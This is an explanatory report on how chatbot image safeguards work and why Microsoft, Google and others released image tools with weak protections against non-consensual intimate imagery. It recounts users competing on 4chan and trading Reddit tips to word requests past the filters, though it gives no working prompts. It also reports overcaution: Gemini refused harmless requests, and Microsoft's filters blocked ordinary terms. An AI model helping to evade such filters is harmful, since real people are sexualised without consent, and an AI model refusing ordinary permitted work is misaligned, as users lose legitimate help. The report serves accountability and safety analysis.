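# Why AI chatbots ship with weak image safeguards when abuse is foreseeable

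## How image safeguards work and what loosening them means

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and xAI's Grok can make pictures from a written description, and several can also edit uploaded photographs. Most people use these features for greeting cards, product mock-ups and old family photographs, but some use them to make sexual pictures of real people. The companies therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that stop a product from making or spreading harmful images, from choices in training to account bans. Several companies have nonetheless released image features after employees or outside groups had called the safeguards weak, or after the companies had described them as weak in their own documents. They tightened the safeguards only once abuse had spread.

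Much of that abuse involves non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII means sexual or undressed images of a real person, including AI-made ones, that are made or shared without that person's consent. CSAM means sexual images of children, including AI-made ones where the law covers them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) counts an AI-made intimate image of a child as both. Nudification, the use of AI to undress a person in a photograph, can produce NCII or CSAM.

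### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph of a woman he has never met and asks a chatbot to show her undressed. Several layers of safeguards could block the request.

The earliest safeguard is applied before the product exists, when a developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns to draw explicit material. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce such material for its newest image models, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). A classifier is a model that scores a request or an image as allowed or not, and blocks it above a set threshold. A system card is a developer's description of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

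Filtering training images offers limited protection, because image models can combine things they learned separately. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tried more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. They then trained models on filtered collections and, for legal and ethical reasons, tested them with a harmless stand-in for CSAM, a child wearing glasses. At most 12 attempts were enough to produce such an image with high probability. Filtering did make the children in the pictures look at least six years older, but anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could undo most of that effect with further training. Removing every picture of a person would be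 more thorough, but the resulting model could not draw people. These measures do little to protect the woman in the holiday photograph, because swimwear and bare skin are common in ordinary photography and a general-purpose developer is unlikely to remove them.

The next safeguard is the chatbot's own refusal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT's first line of defence as the chat model, which can refuse to start the image tool. Because the model has the conversation as context, it can detect an intention that a single sentence would hide. But it acts before the picture exists, so it cannot judge the result, and it cannot check whether the woman agreed.

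The system prompt, the company's standing written instructions to the chatbot, also affects the same decision. Users normally do not see it. A company can rewrite it in minutes without retraining anything, so it is about the quickest layer to tighten or loosen. It applies only to the chatbot, so an image model that a customer calls directly never receives those instructions.

Text classifiers come next, and they handle explicit requests well but context poorly. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 5,940 pairs of a picture and an instruction to each of four image editors. OpenAI's editor refused one unsafe instruction every time but carried out another in a third of cases, although a separate moderation tool had scored the two wordings as equally risky. The most likely explanation is that particular words triggered the refusal.

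A classifier on the uploaded photo has different blind spots. Google's editor refused 87.1% of requests with unsafe wording, and OpenAI's refused 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to improve the quality, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. Both are older models. Sexual pictures were the exception, with OpenAI's editor allowing only 14.8% of edits to them, probably because the industry has had nudity detectors for over a decade. A nudity detector would not flag the holiday photograph, which shows a clothed adult and becomes harmful only in combination with the instruction. OpenAI's September 2026 card accordingly lists a combined analysis of photo and prompt, meant to catch malicious edits.

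The last safeguard before delivery checks the finished image, so it can judge the result however the request was worded. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) reports how well this worked in a deliberately hostile test of an earlier version of the product. Of the forbidden pictures that the model produced, the image check caught 87.3%, the prompt check caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1%. Each check caught pictures that the other missed, but 3.9% got past both. A check that receives only the finished image can also miss partial undressing, because an AI-made picture of a woman in a bikini can look just like a real holiday snapshot. The check would need to compare the picture with the uploaded photo to detect that she was originally wearing a coat.

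Account enforcement works after the fact, but it can use patterns across many requests that a check on a single request would miss. OpenAI's 2025 addendum describes matching every upload against known child sexual abuse material. When a match is confirmed, the company rejects the file, reports it to the US clearing house for such material and bans the account. No such list exists for new images of adults. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers do hold useful evidence: the user's queries, uploaded and downloaded pictures, and internet address. But investigators often need a suspect before they know which provider to ask, and a ban does not retrieve images already made.

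The remaining layer controls where the image goes. If a chatbot returns an image privately, the user still has to publish it, but a chatbot that replies in public, as Grok did on the social network X, creates and distributes the image in a single step. Limiting public posting therefore reduces spread even when every earlier layer has failed. However, the image still exists, and restricting one way of accessing a model leaves the others open.

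Only the training filter and the trained habit of refusing are part of the model itself. Yang and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen editor on their own machines, with no safeguards around it, and it carried out every request. Alibaba's online service, built on the same model, blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual pictures.

Editing a real photograph carries more risk than generating a picture from words. To depict a particular person from words alone, a user normally has to name her, and the model has to have learned her face. That limits the targets mostly to celebrities and gives the word filter a name to block. An uploaded photo supplies the face without a name. As Wyss and colleagues note, any ordinary picture from social media will do, so the possible victims include almost everyone who has ever appeared online. Better editing tools increase the risk by making fakes more convincing. In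 early testing, Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that the latest version keeps people looking like themselves much better than its predecessor did, an improvement that also helps people with harmless aims, such as restoring a family portrait.

### The threshold trade-off

A classifier produces a score, and the company chooses the score at which it blocks. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 image requests a day, of which 10,000 (1%) are abusive. A strict filter that catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones would let through 500 abusive images and refuse 19,800 harmless requests each day. A looser filter that catches 80% and wrongly blocks 0.2% would let through 2,000 abusive images and refuse 1,980 harmless requests.

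Under the looser filter, over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) has dropped by nine-tenths, and successful abuse has quadrupled. A product team might still prefer it, because harmless users complain when they are refused, and they are so numerous that about two in three of the strict filter's refusals fall on them. The looser filter spares roughly twelve harmless users for each additional abusive image. But a refused greeting card causes a moment's annoyance, while a nude picture of a real schoolgirl may circulate for years, and she is probably not a customer whose complaint would appear in the team's figures.

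The abusive share can also change from 1%. If word spreads that a tool undresses people and the share rises to 5%, the looser filter lets through 10,000 abusive images a day at the same threshold.

Real figures show the same trade-off. OpenAI's 2025 addendum reports a test built from the work of outside red teamers, who deliberately try to make a product misbehave. With the prompt and output filters alone, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases and complied with 94.1% of permitted requests. Adding the chatbot's own refusals raised avoidance to 97.1% but cut compliance to 85.6%. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, however, adding the refusals barely changed either figure; compliance with permitted requests fell from 99.6% to 99.3%. Hostile test sets may therefore overstate how much over-refusal ordinary users would notice.

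OpenAI also chose a cautious setting for its classifier that spots children in uploaded photos, because it thought the stakes justified one. In a test, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic child images, but about one in five of its "child" labels was wrong.

The pattern also holds across companies. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared leading image generators of the time and found that those that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would be a perfect match). Some refused a harmless request for a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. A company can reduce both unsafe responses and needless refusals with a better classifier, but not by moving the threshold of an existing one.

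### Three kinds of loosening

"Loosening" can describe different kinds of decisions, which leave different evidence. The most visible is a change to a published policy, which outsiders can read and dispute. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E image models, for example, had technical blocks intended to prevent any picture of a public figure. In March 2025 the company announced that it would allow pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other rules and a right to opt out.

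A company can loosen a threshold without leaving a public trace, because the rules stay the same while the product enforces them less. Outsiders can only infer the change from a rise in the failure rate, the share of forbidden requests that the product carries out. Even then, they cannot easily tell a deliberate change from a bug or a new model that behaves differently.

A new feature can loosen safeguards without anyone deciding to loosen them. A company's filters for written requests may work as before but never check the photographs that users can now upload. The mismatch between words and pictures that Yang and colleagues measured looks like an example of this, and they suggest that current safeguards grew out of systems that checked either text or images. A company can also limit a feature to what its safeguards cover. In March 2025, OpenAI launched photo editing but did not allow edits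 to realistic photographs of children, saying it would evaluate later whether it could permit them safely.

### What counts as foreseeable

Because nearly everything looks predictable after a scandal, abuse should count as foreseeable only if evidence available before launch pointed to roughly that kind of abuse. This evidence can come from earlier incidents with similar products, warnings from staff or outside groups, and the company's own tests. A general remark that people may misuse AI would not qualify, but a red team's report that an image editor undresses women in photos would be almost enough by itself. Earlier incidents elsewhere are weaker evidence about a particular product, but every company has access to them. It is also easier to foresee a kind of abuse than its scale.

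Nudification was already well documented by 2024. In December 2017, Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces on nude bodies. In 2019, the makers of DeepNude, a $50 app that undressed women in photographs, withdrew it after press coverage. BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quoted their reason: "The probability that people will misuse it is too high." Lakatos (2023), in *A Revealing Picture*, a report for the research firm Graphika, counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 undressing services in one month and warned that the services' growth would very likely lead to more harassment, extortion and CSAM.

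In February 2024, AI-made nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. That April, ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed up to child-safety principles for generative AI, according to OpenAI's announcement (2024). xAI was not on the list. Meta (2024) added that it already ran extensive red teaming on child exploitation. In August, San Francisco sued the owners of 16 undressing sites. A company launching a photo editor after these events had good reason to expect that some users would try to undress people with it. The events don't show whether the company knew its own product would comply, and the documents that address that question vary considerably in what they can prove.

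System cards are good evidence of what a company had measured and by what date, but the company chooses the tests. OpenAI cautions that the results in its September 2026 card apply to a fixed set of hostile prompts and the safeguards it tested, so they don't show how often abuse happens in daily use. Leaked documents can reveal internal rules and disputes that no system card would contain, but a leaked page may be a draft or one side of an argument. An unnamed employee's account should be presented with the company's reply.

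Claims in court filings are allegations until a court rules on them or the other side admits them. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) put traffic to the 16 sites at over 200 million visits in six months. The filing proves that the city made that claim publicly in August 2024, so it counts as an outside warning even if the number was wrong. Internal emails or sworn testimony attached to a filing are stronger evidence than the complaint's own account.

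Outside tests show what a product did on certain dates with certain requests. They seldom reveal which layer failed or what the company knew, and an unannounced update can make the results obsolete within days. Results also depend on what the testers counted. Yang and colleagues recorded whether an editor returned a picture but did not judge what it showed, so some of the requests they scored as allowed may have produced harmless images.

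## Microsoft Copilot Designer: an employee's warnings and a product left online

Microsoft's Copilot Designer makes pictures from written descriptions. It uses DALL-E 3, an image model that OpenAI released in October 2023, and adds Microsoft's own safeguards. Microsoft first called the tool Bing Image Creator, and many reports call it Designer. Between December 2023 and March 2024, Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, told his managers, OpenAI, members of Congress and finally a federal regulator that the tool was unsafe. Microsoft left it online and tightened its filters after each round of bad press.

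OpenAI had disclosed one of the weaknesses in its DALL-E 3 system card, published on 3 October 2023. Harmless prompts could occasionally lead the model to produce suggestive pictures, especially of women. Jones quoted the passage in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a letter to Microsoft's board, as proof that both companies had known of the problem before release. The passage shows that OpenAI knew of the tendency, but it describes an early version of the model, so OpenAI may have believed it had fixed the fault by launch.

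Microsoft's filters were oddly strict about some prompts. During the tool's preview, 404 Media, a technology news site, found that it refused prompts for Julius Caesar, and users complained that it had blocked geese and the American flag. Microsoft said it would adjust the filters in response to feedback. In November 2023 it blocked certain terms after users made offensive Disney-style pictures, according to OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023). Two months later, a journalist could still generate images of Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking or taking drugs, as he recalled in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*.

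### A report closed within a day

On 1 December 2023 Jones told his managers that he could get past some of DALL-E 3's safeguards and make violent images. They sent him to Microsoft's internal system for security incidents, where staff closed the case the same day. In a reply that Jones later shared with GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, the staff said they saw no threat to Microsoft's network or user accounts and suggested that he write to OpenAI. He did so on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted at once and would explain later. Jones deleted it but says he never received the explanation.

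Jones almost certainly did this testing on his own initiative, not as part of his job. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reported that he tested the tool in his free time, and TechTarget's *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI* reported Microsoft's statement that he belonged to none of its dedicated red teams. CNN reported that he works on red teaming, but it seems to have taken the phrase from his letter to the board, where he wrote of "my own personal red teaming work", and dropped the word "personal". As an employee, he could reach senior managers, but he had no official role in testing the product and could not say what Microsoft's own red teams had found before launch.

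Microsoft and OpenAI both rejected Jones's central claim once it became public in January. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and that his techniques did not get past the safety filters in any of its image products. It also said a senior product leader had passed his report to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Jones replied that nobody at Microsoft had yet contacted him to discuss his concerns.

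Neither side published the technique, so outsiders can't settle this dispute and have only Jones's word against that of two companies with an interest in denying the bypass. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Jones claimed to have beaten "some of the guardrails", and in a layered system a request can get past one check and still face another. The companies may also have judged that the pictures he obtained were within their rules.

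### The Taylor Swift images

About eight weeks after Jones's first report, sexual AI-made pictures of Taylor Swift spread across X. One stayed up for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. Graphika, which published the 2023 report on undressing services, traced the pictures to 4chan. Users there had competed daily for weeks to find wording that would get past the filters of popular image generators, including Designer and DALL-E. The pictures then spread to Telegram and from there to X.

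The evidence that Microsoft's tool made the Taylor Swift images is good but circumstantial. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* linked them to 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Designer to make images of celebrities. That link does not prove that Designer made any particular image, because people in the channel could have used other tools too. According to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Designer was involved. Some later summaries left out this uncertainty. Columbia Journalism Review, for instance, credited 404 Media with reporting that Designer had generated the Swift images.

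Microsoft changed the product anyway, and a spokesperson told reporters that the company had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution", but did not describe the change. Microsoft's code of conduct already prohibited adult and non-consensual intimate content, so the company was changing only its enforcement. This had limited effect, if any, on the people requesting such images. On 30 January, the day after 404 Media reported the new protections, Graphika still saw requests for fake pictures of Swift, including at least one for violent imagery. Cristina López G., an analyst at the firm, told Bloomberg that members of the group regarded new restrictions "as just another obstacle to 'defeat'".

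That same day Jones wrote to both of Washington State's US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and the state's attorney general. He called the Swift images an example of the abuse he had worried about and said Microsoft had known of the weaknesses. His December letter supports only part of this. In it he warned about violent and disturbing pictures and their effect on children and survivors of violence, but he did not mention sexual images of real people. Microsoft had therefore heard from its own engineer that users could get past the filters, but the public record of nudification and celebrity fakes going back to 2017 is better evidence that NCII was foreseeable.

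### What Jones asked for

On 14 February Jones posted on an internal Microsoft network, calling for the company to take Copilot Designer offline temporarily. He quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said of the Swift images that "we have to act". The post drew over 70,000 views. On 6 March Jones wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

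Jones made two sets of demands, which news coverage tended to merge. He asked Microsoft's board for independent inquiries into whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete his letter, why managers kept marketing products with known risks without disclosing them, and how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents. His letter to the FTC recounted his demands about the product itself. He had urged Microsoft for three months to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. When it declined, he suggested adding warnings to the product and changing the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". By his account, Microsoft had done neither.

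His best-known example used only the prompt "car accident", with no attempt to bypass the safeguards. Copilot Designer once responded with a picture of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car, and it produced several other pictures of women in lingerie around cars. The women were invented, so the pictures were not NCII. Unlike in the Swift case, nobody had asked for anything sexual, so refusing or filtering the prompt would have meant blocking an ordinary phrase. Only changing the model or checking the finished picture could have prevented the failure.

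Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports that CNBC, which broke the story of the March letters, used the standard version of the tool to recreate nearly every scenario Jones described. That answers most of the doubt raised by Mark Beccue, an industry analyst, who told TechTarget that Microsoft's tool had been out for some time and nobody else was reporting the problem. But Tom's Hardware had published complaints in January, and in March its journalist got antisemitic stereotypes by asking for a picture of a Jewish boss.

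How often Designer produced harmful images is much harder to establish. Jones sent the board an archive of more than 200 worrying images but did not say how many requests he had made to collect them. That many from a thousand requests would be a serious failure, but if he had made a million, the rate might compare well with other image generators of the time. Microsoft was in a position to find out. It told TechTarget that it had arranged meetings between Jones and the product's leaders, and had encouraged him to create an anonymous ID so that engineers could look up his prompts and reproduce the results. Its statement did not say what the engineers found, or whether they had done this.

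Jones's criticism of the reporting system is more specific, and Microsoft answered it only in general terms. He wrote that the Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that reached five employees, and that it issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. Jones also told CNBC that the team received more than 1,000 complaints a day and lacked the staff to investigate them all. Microsoft responded that it had feedback tools in the product and "robust internal reporting channels", which it had recommended to him. Jones had used one of these channels on 1 December, and staff had closed his case within hours.

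### Blocked words instead of withdrawal

Two days after the letters, Microsoft changed the tool again. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), citing CNBC, reports that the tool now blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis). It also blocked requests for images of children or teenagers playing with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Neowin quoted Microsoft as saying it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls. But the tool still produced images that showed violent car crashes or raised copyright problems.

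These patches closely match the press coverage. "Pro choice" had produced images of demons eating infants, and blocking the phrase stopped those images but also refused anyone who wanted a pro-choice campaign poster. Microsoft could hardly block "car accident" in the same way, which may be why the tool still produced crash scenes. A word block takes minutes to add and shows reporters that the company has responded. But it doesn't change the model's tendency to produce such images, so another harmless phrase may trigger them.

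Withdrawing Copilot Designer would have dealt with all of these faults at once, but it was harder for Microsoft to accept than a delay before launch would have been. By March the company had customers using the tool and had just run a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot with the line "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." Jones pointed out that Google had recently paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, which showed that a large company could do it. Still, to justify withdrawal, Jones had to show that the whole product was unsafe, while Microsoft could reply to one example at a time.

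Withdrawing the product was also arguably more than the problem required. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT used the same model but its own safeguards already dealt with many of the issues. If so, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem by improving its own checks, without waiting for OpenAI to retrain DALL-E 3. That weakens the case for Jones's December demand that OpenAI suspend the model everywhere, but it makes Microsoft's position look worse, because OpenAI was already running better safeguards on the same model.

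Cost can explain why a company would not pull a popular product. It explains less well why Microsoft left an "Everyone" rating on an app that sometimes added women in underwear to images of car crashes, since changing the rating was a smaller request that needed no engineering. A higher rating would have shrunk the audience and conceded Jones's point. Either could have been the reason, but Microsoft's public replies to him did not explain the decision. Jones's account does not establish the motive, or why the lawyers wanted his LinkedIn letter removed. He wrote that he did not know whether they were trying to avoid bad press.

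The FTC confirmed receiving his letter and declined to comment further. There has been no public sign since then that the agency acted on it.

### Copilot's photo editing in 2026

Copilot can now edit uploaded photographs, which creates a greater risk for people who are not famous. The best recent evidence about its safeguards comes from leaked documents that Cox (2026) described in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* for 404 Media. They include real users' prompts and photographs, instructions for contractors who rate Copilot's edits, and messages between the contractors. Users had asked Copilot to shorten a real woman's skirt, enlarge women's breasts and put people into sexual positions. One contractor reported a prompt that seemed designed to produce a suggestive picture of a group of young girls. An unnamed person who rates the edits said many of the prompts were "sexual in nature and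 dubiously consensual" and that the faces were never hidden.

In a typical task, the contractor sees the prompt, the original photograph and two edits, and picks the better edit. TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026) lists the criteria: whether Copilot made the requested change, left the rest of the picture alone, avoided visible defects and produced a good image overall. The criteria do not include consent, and flagging abusive requests is not the contractors' job. One contractor complained of having to judge "what model generated the appropriate bust size".

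So at least some sexual requests got past Copilot's refusals and filters far enough to produce edits for rating. The documents give no failure rate, and the contractor's remark suggests that some tasks compare different models, so users may never have received some of those edits. Microsoft's reply to 404 Media, reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), was about privacy. The company said it uses customer data as its terms allow, including to improve its products and enforce its code of conduct. If Microsoft uses these ratings to train Copilot, which the product-improvement purpose would permit, a contractor who follows the instructions and rewards the more faithful edit is teaching the model to carry out such requests better.

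## Google Gemini: a pause over images of people, then a return

Google first made the opposite error, releasing an image generator that interfered with harmless requests. In early February 2024, the company added image generation, including images of people, to its Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope sometimes got women or people of colour, and Gemini refused some requests for white people, as Albergotti reported in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024). About three weeks after the launch, Google switched off images of people. It brought them back in August, at first only for paying users. A year later it released a photo editor, which some users soon misused on ordinary photographs of women.

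### The faults of February 2024

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's public explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity. The generator also did this where it made no sense, as in prompts about a particular historical setting. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

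Gemini was overcautious only in its refusals. The images of Vikings and popes came from tuning that changes what a model draws without blocking anything, so moving a filter's threshold would not have fixed them. Raghavan said Google had also tuned Gemini to avoid sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and he reported no failure with that tuning. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Google's safeguards against NCII had been too strict.

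The feature went through several internal reviews before launch, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited by SiliconANGLE (2024), but Google had not tested "all the ways that the feature might deliver unexpected results". No company could test all of them, but these failures looked easy to find. Raghavan gave "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" as prompts that Gemini should follow exactly. A tester who ran a few dozen prompts like these, plus some historical ones, would probably have noticed the problem within a day. It is less clear that testing would have caught the excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that it developed "over time" but not whether that was before or after launch, and a pre-launch test cannot catch a change that comes later.

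In a memo that Albergotti published in full, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes, "robust evals and red-teaming" and unspecified structural changes. That list fits Bloomberg's account of incomplete testing. In April, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving its responsible-AI researchers into Google DeepMind, the division that builds its models, standardising launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red teaming. Raghavan had promised "extensive testing" before images of people returned, but neither he nor Pichai promised to publish the results.

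### Six months later, for paying users

The pause lasted about six months. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that paying subscribers would be able to generate images of people again in an "early access version", starting in English. The feature returned with a new model, Imagen 3. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and "excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes". The last rule left Google to decide how much gore, violence or sexual content was excessive.

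Google cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles as evidence that the feature was ready. It gave no results from any of them. The extensive testing may well have taken place, but outsiders couldn't compare how often Gemini drew the wrong people, or refused a reasonable request, before and after the pause.

The release was cautious. In October, PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported that free users could use Imagen 3 for everything except images of people, which still required a subscription costing $19.99 a month. Free users began to get that feature later, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. A staged release exposes fewer users to a fault while the company looks for it, and a user who has paid by card is easier to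 hold to account.

### Nano Banana and what its model cards measure

Google dropped most of that caution with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the photo editor it marketed as Nano Banana. On 26 August 2025, Google began offering it to all users of the Gemini app to catch up with OpenAI's image tools and draw users from ChatGPT, as Zeff reported in *Google Gemini's AI image model gets a 'bananas' upgrade* (2025). Subscribers did not get early access, although Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image* lists the developers' version as a preview until October.

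Google promoted the editor for keeping faces consistent from one edit to the next. A year earlier, it had ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people, which is what an editor produces when it preserves the face in an uploaded photo. Google must therefore have narrowed or abandoned that limit for uploads. The loosening came through a new feature, and Google's ban on sexually explicit content stayed in place.

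Google soon released better versions. Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, can combine up to 14 images and keep the likeness of up to five people, according to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*. *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) introduced a faster model, which Google launched in February 2026, followed by a lighter version in June. The current model is Nano Banana 2.1, whose model card is dated 6 October 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index.

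Model cards are Google's shorter equivalent of OpenAI's system cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) has the most informative safety figures, but it covers the text model behind the first Nano Banana, which cannot generate images itself, and was published two months before that image editor. In automated tests, the model's answers broke Google's safety policies more often than those of its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 8.7 percentage points for written prompts and 12.9 points for prompts with pictures. Its score for following instructions was 33.5 points higher. An April preview of the same model had shown smaller increases in violations, of 4.1 and 9.6 points respectively.

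Google staff who checked the flagged answers found that they were overwhelmingly either false alarms or "not egregious", and that the real lapses mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often in fiction. In separate tests, evaluators outside the development team found child safety about as good as before. But the card gives only changes in the violation rate, so a reader cannot tell whether it rose from 1% to about 10% or from 20% to about 29%. A lapse that is minor in a short story may also be serious in an edited photograph of a real person. Tests of written answers cannot show whether the image editor inherited the tendency.

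The published numbers for image models measure quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, gives results for 16 kinds of task. Human raters judged the pictures, and each model received an Elo score, which rises as the model wins more comparisons. Nano Banana Pro scored 1,176 for editing characters, against 1,075 for the first Nano Banana. The card has no safety score, but it lists the methods Google used, including red teaming and a review before release, and the content Google tries to prevent, including CSAM and sexually explicit material. The card does not mention undressing or the consent of real people, though it refers readers to Google's general use policies and to the card for the underlying text model.

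Google's quality tests for the model included "virtual try on", which means changing the clothes on a person in a picture. The model card does not show how often the model would remove a person's clothes. The known limitations it lists are faults such as blurry small print and confusion between left and right.

Google DeepMind's next two cards are *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), for Nano Banana 2, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), for the lighter version. Both repeat the safety passages almost word for word, again without results. The June card adds quality scores for pictures in the style of social media trends. On its product page for Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind mentions red teaming and evaluations on "content safety, including child safety, and representation", but gives no figures for them there. OpenAI's cards have limits too, but they report what share of forbidden pictures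 each check caught in a test.

### Misuse of the editing tools

In May 2025, three months before Nano Banana, Google released Try It On, a separate shopping tool that shows a user wearing a chosen garment. *Google's New AI Puts Breasts on Minors—And J. D. Vance* describes a test in which journalists uploaded photographs of famous men and chose women's clothes. The tool gave the US vice-president, the head of OpenAI and the Pope breasts, in some cases when the garment was only a T-shirt, though the journalists had not asked for any change to the men's bodies. Anyone at Google who read the report had reason to check whether the company's next image editor would also sexualise people in photographs.

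Nano Banana Pro had a milder version of this fault. When a reporter for The Verge, a technology news site, used it to make a greetings card, it removed his shirt without being asked, according to Briefly's *Google's new AI image creator took my shirt off*. A prompt filter could not have caught this, as with Microsoft's "car accident" pictures, but a model that edits better can help. Google has since moved Google Pics, its image-editing app, to Nano Banana 2.1, which is less likely to make edits users didn't ask for, as Gangwar reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026).

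The clearest evidence of deliberate abuse came in December 2025, when the magazine WIRED reported that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to put fully clothed women into bikinis. Mwende's summary of the report, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025), describes a since-deleted Reddit thread in which users traded ways of getting such pictures out of Gemini. One user had posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to change it. WIRED's journalists then reproduced the problem in both chatbots with simple prompts, according to the website Legal Service India.

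Google replied that it bans sexually explicit content and that its systems keep improving. But a bikini is not sexually explicit by most definitions, and a rule about explicitness does not cover the actual wrong, which is that the woman never agreed. Neither WIRED's test nor the thread gives a failure rate, so Gemini may have blocked most such requests, and the thread may have collected the exceptions.

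Developers who build on Google's models may face the same gap. In *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, a post on Google's forum, a developer complained that users were making borderline explicit pictures even though the app's filters were set to the strictest available threshold. This is one unverified complaint, and the developer may have misunderstood what the settings control.

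The tools also produced political fakes. Ricker reported in *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* (2025) that in November 2025 Gemini had few filters and made pictures of the White House on fire and of a second gunman at the scene of John F. Kennedy's assassination.

Google did not identify a patch in its answer to WIRED. The moderation that followed was on Reddit, where the threads were removed and some forums were banned. Google may have tightened Gemini's filters without announcing it. It kept adding an invisible watermark, SynthID, which marks a picture as AI-made. The watermark could help a woman prove a photograph is fake, but it does not prevent anyone from making or sharing it.

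### Whether the pause made companies fear over-refusal

One explanation for this permissiveness is that the 2024 pause made AI companies fear over-refusal more than abuse. Google did work on refusals afterwards. In its June 2025 card, it said its new models were more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused", and listed a "preachy" tone among the main remaining safety limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for the text model under Nano Banana 2, reports a separate measure of "unjustified refusals". Neither passage mentions the events of 2024, so the connection is an inference. OpenAI discusses ahistorical images in a system card, which suggests that it had noticed the problem but not that it had become less worried about abuse.

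Attention to refusals does not have to make a model less safe, either. If the minus signs in the Gemini 3 Flash card mean what they did in the earlier card, Gemini 3 Flash broke the safety policies less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, by 3.1 percentage points on text prompts and 2.3 on prompts with images.

The timing also fits poorly with the theory that the pause made Google afraid of refusing too much. When Google brought back images of people in August 2024, it limited them to paying users and banned realistic pictures of identifiable individuals. It relaxed its restrictions a year later, when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and competition explains that change more directly. The rest of the industry did not move in one direction either. Microsoft's users were complaining about excessive blocks in 2023, before Gemini's troubles, and Microsoft blocked more words in March 2024,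 weeks after Google's pause.

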